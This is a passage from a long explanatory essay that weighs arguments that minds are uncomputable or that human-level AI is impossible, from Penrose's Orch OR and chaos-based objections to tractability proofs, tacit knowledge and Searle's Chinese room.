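Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, used such a control group, with different drugs. They gave 12 mice epothilone D, a closely related stabiliser, every day for two weeks and gave 12 others salt water. Half the treated mice lost the righting reflex at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for the others. The drug made the mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the prediction. Another stabiliser, paclitaxel, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise. Half of them lost the reflex at 1.05%, compared with 0.98% for the control group. Neither drug significantly changed how quickly the anaesthetic took effect.

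Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, say that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang say that it broadly replicated the rat result. The mouse study supports an interaction, but it does not confirm a prediction about stabilisers, because two stabilisers had opposite effects. Nor does it refute the rat result, because the studies used different species, drugs and doses. Ma and Wang are right to call for larger, preregistered studies in independent laboratories.

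Even a firm result would have ordinary explanations. Microtubules carry materials around neurons, and a drug that disrupted this could change how the brain responds to an anaesthetic. Isoflurane also has other known targets. The review *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* attributes its action mainly to GABA-A receptors, which inhibit neurons, and *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues, 2025) identifies another protein. Supporters of Orch OR reply that no combination of receptors fully explains anaesthesia (*The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*).

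Khan and colleagues accept that ordinary theories could accommodate their result, but argue that only microtubule theories predicted it. That is some evidence that microtubules play a role in consciousness, but not that the role involves quantum mechanics, let alone anything uncomputable.

### The step without a test

No experiment has tested whether collapse is uncomputable, and nobody has a theory of uncomputable collapse precise enough to test. Penrose's formula gives only a collapse time, which a Turing machine can calculate. In both textbook quantum mechanics and Diósi's equation, the outcome is random, with computable probabilities. Even if the underground detectors had found the radiation Diósi predicted, they would have supported a kind of collapse that a Turing machine with a source of random digits can simulate.

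Penrose attributes the uncomputable element to undiscovered laws in a future theory that goes beyond quantum mechanics. Without those laws, experimenters do not know what pattern to look for in the outcomes of collapses. Copeland and colleagues regard the idea as a serious hypothesis but find "not a shred of empirical evidence" for it. They suggest that it might not need new physics, because the spectral gap problem is undecidable in current quantum mechanics. But a computer can still simulate any finite lattice, so that result gives little reason to think that a brain is uncomputable.

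Copeland and colleagues also find that Penrose's reasons for wanting uncomputable physics count against some kinds of uncomputable physics too. Turing described "oracle machines", which are Turing machines with an extra operation that no Turing machine can perform, such as determining whether any given program halts. If the argument from Gödel's theorem shows that mathematicians do not follow any Turing-machine procedure that they can know to be sound, it shows the same for oracle-machine procedures, however strong the oracle. Penrose noticed this in 1994 and suggested that understanding might not be equivalent to any particular oracle machine. It is therefore unclear what physical process would meet his requirements, since even a microtubule that solved the halting problem would not be enough.

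Thought would also have to use the uncomputable process. A process that only made neurons fire slightly earlier or later would not help anyone prove theorems. Penrose and Hameroff have not explained how the collapse of a superposition in a microtubule would help a mathematician recognise that a statement is true.

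## Chaos, complexity and whether a brain can be modelled

Penrose turned to undiscovered physics for something in the brain that no computer could reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, think that ordinary physics already rules out artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith a philosopher. Both are strict materialists, who believe that a brain is only matter, but matter too complex for anyone to model. They defended their argument against critics in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. In outline, it runs:

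1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a person living in a natural and social environment.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms do no more than carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, has parts that change over time, differ in kind, and interact through several physical forces at once. It takes in energy from outside, so it does not settle into equilibrium, and its behaviour depends on a changing context. It is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that its past is a poor guide to its future. The opposite is a "logic system", such as a simple machine whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

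Most of the dispute is about step 2. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, observes that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. That makes step 2 true almost by definition, but then step 1 needs evidence that human intelligence depends on such a system. He also finds that the book considers only *known* kinds of mathematical model, although it would have to rule out every other kind too to prove impossibility.

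In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system, which for a brain would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They make an important concession, which is that they do not claim the system's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Mechanism requires only that a suitable Turing machine exists, whether or not anyone can find it, so their argument does not count against mechanism. They also write that processes nobody can model are not computable, but given the concession, this can only mean that nobody could write the program.

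They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows only one course of events and cannot predict an open environment either. A simulation that did as well as the original brain would be as intelligent as the brain's owner, at least in its behaviour.

### Ergodicity

One can average a quantity that changes over time either along a single long history or across many possible histories at the same moment. In an ergodic system, the two averages agree for almost every starting point.

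The formal definition starts with a set of possible states, a rule T that takes each state to the next, and a probability measure that T leaves unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T never leads into or out of has probability 0 or 1. It therefore has no separate regions in which it could get stuck. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the long-run average of any reasonable quantity f then equals its expected value:

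lim (1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] = E[f], as n grows without limit

A non-ergodic system can be easy to model. If many people each toss a coin once and glue it to a table as it landed, about half of the coins will show heads, but any single coin will show heads all the time or never. The coins are non-ergodic because the average across all of them differs from the average of one coin over time.

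Landgrebe and Smith give a more interesting example, a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% per round. But a win and a loss multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so in the long run a typical player loses about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

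A few lines of code can simulate this gamble. The program starts with 100, tosses a simulated coin, multiplies by 1.5 or 0.6, and repeats. It can also calculate the probability of every outcome, because wealth after 100 rounds depends only on the number of wins, which leaves 101 possible amounts. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

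They also use non-ergodicity to argue that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence. Learning systems fit a model to past examples, and the usual mathematical guarantees assume that future examples come from the same probability distribution. If the distribution changes, good results on past data don't guarantee good results on new data.

The gamble shows how a learner can sometimes overcome this problem. A player's wealth may reach new levels, so a program that learned only which amounts were common would fail. But a program that compared each round's wealth with the previous round's would soon discover the two multipliers, and could apply them to any amount. Some real-world processes may have no stable rule to learn, but then people have no guarantee of success either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people respond well to new situations without any preparation, and that this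 is what intelligence is. But if people can do this without a guarantee, the lack of a guarantee does not show that machines can't.

### How well people cope

The philosopher Jonathan Simon finds an argument in the book about how people get by in a complex world. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, states it like this:

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model accurately enough for the purpose at hand.
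2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by modelling some of these systems accurately enough.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and replies that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then nobody copes. People do not know whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so they take an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means getting by as people do, with rules of thumb that sometimes fail, then the third premise is unsupported, because computers can follow rules of thumb too.

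The two men agree that this argument is flawed but say they never made it. They insist that a computer is a logic system and does not become a complex system by producing similar output. This distinction hardly matters for mechanism, which is a claim about output.

Simon also points out that an approximate model is often good enough. No general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity, and such systems can be chaotic. NASA has nevertheless collected samples from one asteroid and deliberately changed the path of another.

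### Chaos on a digital computer

Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, raises a problem that would remain even with the right equations. Quantities in a brain vary continuously, but a digital computer can represent only a finite set of numbers. In a chaotic system, the small differences this introduces grow until the simulation behaves like a different system. Highfield, a science writer, is mainly concerned with consciousness, but the problem would affect behaviour as well.

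The simplest example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Two numbers that first differ in their hundredth digit will therefore differ in their first digit after 99 steps.

Starting from 1/3, the map goes to 2/3, back to 1/3, and so on for ever. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…. Computers usually store such numbers in "double precision", which keeps 53 significant binary digits and treats the rest as zeros. Each step removes one digit, so after 54 steps the computer reaches 0 and stays there. It makes no rounding errors along the way, since it can double these numbers exactly. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2018) calculates that a random starting number lasts about 53 steps on average.

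The computer can easily store more digits. The first 20 digits of the answer after a million steps are digits 1,000,001 to 1,000,020 of the starting number, and storing that many digits takes about 125 kilobytes. Each further step needs one more bit. Storing 1/3 as two whole numbers, 1 and 3, takes even less space and lets the computer follow the map exactly for as long as it runs.

Other multipliers cause errors that are harder to notice. In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) worked out the averages that a computer would get if it ran for ever from a random starting number. They used single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits and has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 3/2 in place of 2, every run ended in one of ten repeating cycles, the longest with 11,050 steps, whereas the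 true map has infinitely many cycles. The results looked plausible, but some averages were wrong by 7.5%, and with a multiplier of 4/3 the error reached 14%.

Boghosian and colleagues write that greater precision cannot fix the problem. Tufts Now (2019) quotes Coveney as saying that chaotic systems are "richer than any digital computer can capture". According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), he bases a similar claim on Sharkovskii's theorem. The theorem implies that a continuous map on an interval with a cycle of three steps also has cycles of every other length, but a finite list of numbers can contain only finitely many cycles.

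This is correct for a computer that fixes its number of digits in advance and then runs for ever. But a Turing machine has an unlimited tape, and the bold physical thesis requires only a chosen accuracy over a finite time. Given that accuracy and time, the machine can calculate how many digits it needs for a map like these and start with that many.

Even 53 digits are enough if the aim is only to produce typical behaviour. Suppose that at each step of the doubling map, the computer fills the last place with a random 0 or 1 instead of always using 0. The sequence then never collapses. It has exactly the right statistics, because it is what someone who could read only 53 digits would see if the true map started from a random number. Neurons are also constantly subject to random disturbances, including voltage fluctuations caused by heat.

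Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, show that statistics computed from chaotic simulations can be unreliable at reduced precision. They studied four simple maps, including the logistic map, which takes x to 4x(1 − x). In single precision, the logistic map's computed statistics were most accurate after 95 steps, and the error eventually grew to about 200 times its minimum. Adding a digit of precision sometimes made the final error worse. They suggest combining many shorter runs instead of using one long one.

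They also acknowledge that weather and climate models work well at low precision, perhaps because a simulation with many variables has far more possible states than one with a single variable. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) reports that the longest cycle grows as the square root of the number of available values. If that held for a simulation with a thousand double-precision variables, the length of its longest cycle would be a number with more than 9,000 digits. A simulated brain would have far more variables, and nobody would need to run it for nearly that long.

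### One particular brain or a typical one

Chaos makes it hard to predict a particular person. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. A chance event in a single cell could therefore soon change the exact pattern of firing across many others. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire rather than on the exact timing of each spike.

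If human brains are chaotic, even a perfect physical copy of someone's brain would soon differ from the original, but nobody would call the copy unintelligent for that reason.

Simon finds a second argument in the book, which is that brains are complex systems, so nobody can emulate them faithfully enough, and they are therefore not computers. He replies that "faithfully enough" could mean predicting everything that one person will do, or only behaving as some human or other might. The first may well be impossible, but that would not show that brains are not computers, because artificial neural networks are undoubtedly computers and nobody can predict one exactly without knowing its exact parameters. Chaos does not rule out the second kind of emulation.

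He adds that a machine might behave noticeably differently from any human and still be intelligent. Drum machines of the 1980s could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people made music with them.

### Models of real nervous systems

Landgrebe and Smith's practical claim, that nobody can get the information needed to model a brain, is easier to test on small pieces of nervous tissue. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex would fire, given all its incoming signals, and found that they needed five to eight layers. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it did not, their best network assigned a higher probability of firing to the first about 99% of the time. Neurons are silent in most milliseconds, so even a network with this score can still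 miss spikes or predict ones that don't occur.

The main limitation is that the "neuron" was itself a detailed computer simulation. The result shows that a neural network can closely imitate the best available equations for a cortical neuron, but not how well those equations describe a living one.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

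Models of the fruit fly have done better, at least for some behaviours. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections from a map of an adult fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly identified neurons that real flies use to start feeding. About nine in ten of the predictions they tested in experiments were right, though the experiments mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which are fairly simple responses. The model leaves out spontaneous firing, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state.

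Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues dealt with missing information differently. They knew the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, but not how strongly the connections acted or how quickly the cells responded, so they estimated these values by training the simulated network to detect motion. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is evidence that modellers don't have to measure every parameter, because knowing what a circuit does can help them estimate the rest.

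The human brain is far larger than a fly's visual system, with about 86 billion neurons, and its wiring has not been completely mapped. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, lists such a map as one of three requirements for emulation, along with recordings of neural activity and models that combine the two. The results from the worm suggest why the recordings are necessary. Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody currently has the information to emulate a human brain. But the fly models give some reason to doubt that the obstacle is permanent, since they predict real behaviour and brain activity without describing anything close to every particle.

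The argument also assumes that a machine can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain. Rapaport rejects this because he sees the aim of AI as finding out how much of cognition is computable, and copying a brain is only one possible method. Human abilities cover a wide range, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within it. Engineers often succeed without a complete model of the natural system that inspired them. Aeroplanes, for example, flew long before anyone could calculate the turbulent flow of air around a bird's wing.

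## Common sense, relevance and the limits of feasible computation

Even a machine not modelled on the brain would have to finish its calculations in a reasonable time. Several arguments against human-level AI concern this limit. Their proponents hold that common sense, or learning it, would take far too much computation.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

A problem is tractable if a real brain or machine could solve it with the time and memory it has. Computer scientists make this precise by asking how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input. In a polynomial method, it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. In an exponential method, each addition to the input multiplies it, as with 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, the times compare like this:

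| Input size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

With the exponential method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time.

The Cobham-Edmonds thesis, named after two papers from 1965, identifies feasible computation with polynomial time. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, though Ladha and colleagues observe that nearly all the polynomial problems people care about need only low powers of n. One is linear programming, which includes finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The first known method, from 1947, takes about 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, while the best current one takes about n²·³⁸. Yet engineers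 used the 1947 method successfully for decades, because the inputs that make it slow rarely arise in practice.

Many other problems have no known polynomial method, although a proposed answer is easy to check. Suppose a detective has to settle a hundred yes-or-no questions, given a list of statements such as "the butler lied, or the gardener lied, or the window was open". She can quickly check whether one set of answers fits every statement, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers. The class NP contains the problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The detective's problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

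NP-hardness is about the worst cases as inputs grow, so particular cases may be easy. For example, a fast method exists if each of the detective's statements mentions only two facts.

### The tractable cognition thesis

In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij proposed the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that a theory of a mental ability is credible only if a brain could finish the computation it describes in time. Even if each of a brain's 86 billion neurons could test a thousand of the detective's sets of answers per second, testing all of them would take about 470 million years.

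Van Rooij (2018) lists theories that researchers have described as intractable, including theories of planning, vision, belief revision and grammar learning. People do plan and see, so by her thesis the theories have to change. Psychologists often defend such a theory by saying that people compute what it describes using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject this defence and recommend revising the theory instead. A heuristic that often gives different answers from the theory does not explain how people arrive at the theory's answers. If people use the heuristic, the theory should describe the easier problem that the heuristic solves.

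### The frame problem

Common sense seems to require a great deal of computation because almost anything might be relevant. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original "frame problem" in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about actions has to represent both what each action changes and the many things it doesn't. Philosophers widened this into the problem of deciding what is relevant without checking everything.

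Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and is still listing thousands of things to ignore when its time runs out.

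The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that ordinary thinking faces this problem all the time, because any belief may be relevant to any other. A computer could easily check every pair among a person's thousand beliefs, since there are only about half a million, but there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations of all sizes.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert. He places Fodor's argument among those claiming that human-level language *may* be intractable, because Fodor does not claim that people always solve the frame problem exactly. They plainly don't, since someone who remembers to buy milk may forget that the shop is shut for a public holiday. Simon's reply to Landgrebe and Smith, that a machine can also get by with rules of thumb, applies here too.

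### Relevance realisation

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, think that rules of thumb do not escape the problem. To choose a suitable rule, a person must recognise what kind of situation she is in, and to do that she must already have picked out the features that matter. They call this ability relevance realisation and attribute it to every living thing, including bacteria. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

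1. Organisms live in a "large world". The features that might matter in it form no definite list and have no property in common.
2. An algorithm works in a "small world", within a vocabulary and rules fixed beforehand.
3. To choose the right vocabulary for a problem, an algorithm would have to search among possible vocabularies. That search would need a vocabulary of its own, and so on without end.
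4. Organisms do manage to pick out what is relevant.
5. So they do not do it by following an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues do not prove uncomputability in Turing's sense. Such a proof needs an exactly defined question, like whether a program halts, and they hold that relevance has no exact general definition. They mention Gödel's theorem only as a parallel. They also do not show intractability, which would require some account of how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

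The regress in step 3 also stops as soon as something picks out features without searching for them. The bacterium *E. coli* has receptors for certain chemicals, inherited from ancestors that survived. It compares the current concentration of sugar with that of a few seconds ago, and tends to keep swimming in the same direction if the concentration is rising. The bacterium never surveys all the features of its surroundings to decide that sugar matters, and a short program can imitate what it does.

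Step 2 is true of a program's basic symbols, but these don't have to represent the features that matter in a problem. For example, a brain simulation could have a fixed vocabulary of particles and forces. If the bold thesis holds for brains, the simulation would pick out relevant features as well as the brain itself.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realisation, but stress that simulating a process is different from being that process. To that extent they are arguing against computationalism rather than mechanism. But they also claim that no algorithmic model can fully capture how organisms behave, partly because an organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually shape one another. Mutual influence alone does not make a process impossible to simulate, since computers routinely model predator and prey populations that depend on each other.

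Their argument does give good reason to think that nobody has a general theory of relevance, and perhaps that nobody could write one. The lack of such a theory would be a serious obstacle for a programmer who had to list in advance everything that might matter, but it is less of one for a machine that can learn.

### A proof about learning to behave like a human

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious argument about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples. They assume that human thinking is computation, and even allow that a fast program for it exists, but they claim that finding such a program from data is intractable.

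They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She can draw samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 1,000 and a power of 2, that value is one in a million. Dr Ingenia can also fail some of the time, as long as her probability of success meets the same kind of condition.

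The proof links this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle provides samples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. It also comes with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of length at most k predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than guessing. The problem is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given the widely believed but unproven assumption that no fast method, even one using random choices, solves every problem in NP. The rest of the proof goes like this:

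1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its single digits as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run M on the samples several times.
3. Test each program that M produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If it does noticeably better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
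5. This answer is very probably right. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find a program that beats guessing in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no program short enough to count can noticeably beat guessing.
6. So M would provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore M does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say that careful tests will show how they differ from people. In their view, learning one ability at a time would not help, because a fast way of learning the parts and fitting them together would also be a fast way of learning the whole.

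### Whether the proof is about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in step 2. The proof introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour but then treats it as any distribution that a fast process can sample from. A method could be very good at learning human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle's meaningless strings, so the contradiction in step 6 does not arise. The theorem shows only that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of this kind, which computer scientists already knew in outline.

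Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Neural networks have done this since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that photographs are small, since they allow that small cases may be solvable in practice. But Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning to tell images with above-average brightness from darker ones, which stays easy however large the images are.

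Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. This is a reply to a possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour is varied enough to count as almost arbitrary. The requirement that a fast process can generate the data does not capture this structure. It also allows cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody is expected to learn them from examples.

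Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper. If the data included only the encrypted messages, without the secret key, no learner could predict them. But that would be because the data lacked what mattered, which is hardly an interesting limit on AI. If the data also included the person's written working, learning might be much easier.

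A successful proof would also have to deal with "inductive bias", the tendency of any learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, a bias that suits photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that no such bias suits human behaviour.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* feasible to learn. The journal that published the original proof has since published his objection, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered it.

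The theorem's low standard is a further reason to doubt that the theorem applies to people. If it applied to conversation, no feasible system could do noticeably better than chance at giving replies that a human might give, at least in complicated conversations. A random string of a hundred letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, but language models often give sensible replies to complicated questions. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that current systems fail even this low standard, and cite studies in which models handled unusual sentences badly. Those failures are evidence that models differ from people, but a system can differ from people and still do far better than chance.

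### Knowledge that nobody can write down

An older argument is that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words. From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this idea against programs that reasoned with explicit facts and rules. A learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver does it without one. Applying any rule also takes judgement, and if that judgement came from another rule, applying that rule would take judgement too. Dreyfus concluded that rules depend on skills and habits that are not themselves rules.

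The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a similar case in his essay "Turing's Mistake". SciTechDaily reports that he lists five kinds of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, practical skills, and cultural background. His argument has three main steps:

1. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. A computer can use only what somebody can represent in a form it can process.
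3. Nobody knows how people's bodies hold tacit knowledge, so nobody can represent it for a computer.

Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to record common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, still not enough to make expert systems behave like experts.

Cyc's history is good evidence that people cannot write down all their common sense, but a learning system does not need them to. A neural network that learns to read handwritten digits can start with random connection weights. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After training, the network can read handwritten digits that were not in its examples, although no programmer gave it a rule for telling a 4 from a 9.

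Denning accepts that neural networks may develop their own tacit knowledge, which people cannot read. This concession largely gives up the argument from representation, because a computer could then hold knowledge that nobody can state. He can still maintain that this knowledge differs from the human kind. He also doubts that a robot could grasp how a violinist feels while playing, but that doubt is about experience, not about whether the robot could play well.

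In the 1980s, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued that a neural network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared human needs and had a human-like body. This is partly a prediction about performance, so experiments can test it.

### Tests of common sense and physical skill

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone cannot determine the answer. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model got 90% of the original questions right. They also built a larger and harder set, on which their best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the harder set in 2023.

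These scores probably overstate the models' common sense, because some questions contain accidental clues and others may have appeared in training data. But the models came close to human scores on a test designed to require common sense, without human bodies or a database like Cyc.

Robots have begun to show something similar. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested RT-2, a robot controller trained on text and images from the web and on recorded robot movements. In situations missing from the robot recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system. When researchers asked which object in front of it could help to hammer in a nail, it chose a rock, though nobody had told it that hardness and weight were the relevant features.

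In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training. The robot was far clumsier than a person, and the company acknowledged that it often made mistakes. Dreyfus's prediction has therefore held up better for physical skills than for language, where he would have expected the lack of a body to be a severe handicap.

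### Limits that apply to brains too

Guerzhoy finds that many arguments against language models, even those that seem to be about what is computable, rest on the claim that machines could not learn human abilities from a feasible amount of data. Nobody has proved this, and anyone who tries has to explain how people acquire those abilities.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons take about a millisecond to fire. Someone who recognises a face in half a second therefore does it in only a few hundred sequential steps, although many neurons work at once. Since people can recognise faces, the task can't be intractable for every physical system. A hardness proof could separate brains from machines only if brains used a faster kind of physical process that machines could not, and there is no evidence that they do. Otherwise, the proof would imply that people solve an easier problem than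 the one it covers, and a machine could solve that easier problem too.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025) describes a 2021 proof by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues that working out which mental process produced a given pattern of behaviour is intractable in general, and in some versions uncomputable, even with complete and error-free data. Human psychologists face this limit as much as any machine does, but they have still learned about particular mental processes.

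A defender of the 2024 proof could say that children do not learn to be human from examples alone, because evolution has given them a human brain. Guerzhoy replies that evolution was also a physical process. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that such an event happened.

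Hardness proofs concern the worst cases in an endless family of problems, whereas evolution had to produce human intelligence only once, and that may not have been one of the hard cases. It may still have taken a great deal of computation. Evolution had about four billion years and an enormous number of organisms to work with. Engineers have far less time, but they can start from human knowledge and a vast record of human behaviour. They can estimate how much data and computing power they need only by building systems and measuring how performance improves with scale.

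## Whether computing a mind is the same as having one

If a computer could talk, joke and prove theorems as well as a person does, that would settle mechanism, the claim that some Turing machine could behave as people do. We still wouldn't know whether the computer understood or felt anything, or whether human thinking is itself computation (computationalism). Most of the arguments below start from the premise that a computer could behave this way, and are about computationalism or the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind.

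### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacks the claim that the right program is enough, which he calls "strong AI". His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, a program of this kind could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Searle imagines doing the program's work himself:

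1. Searle knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with a set of rules, in English, for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
2. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.
3. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing that could give it understanding and that he lacks.
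5. So the computer does not understand Chinese either. Since a person could follow any other program in the same way, no program is enough for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also allows that something other than neurons might produce a mind, just as some chemical other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But a program only specifies how to manipulate symbols, and he holds that this can never give the symbols meaning. If he is right, brains do not produce understanding just by running a program either, so his argument also counts against computationalism. It does not count against mechanism, since step 2 assumes that a program could produce the right answers.

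According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and the whole system might understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

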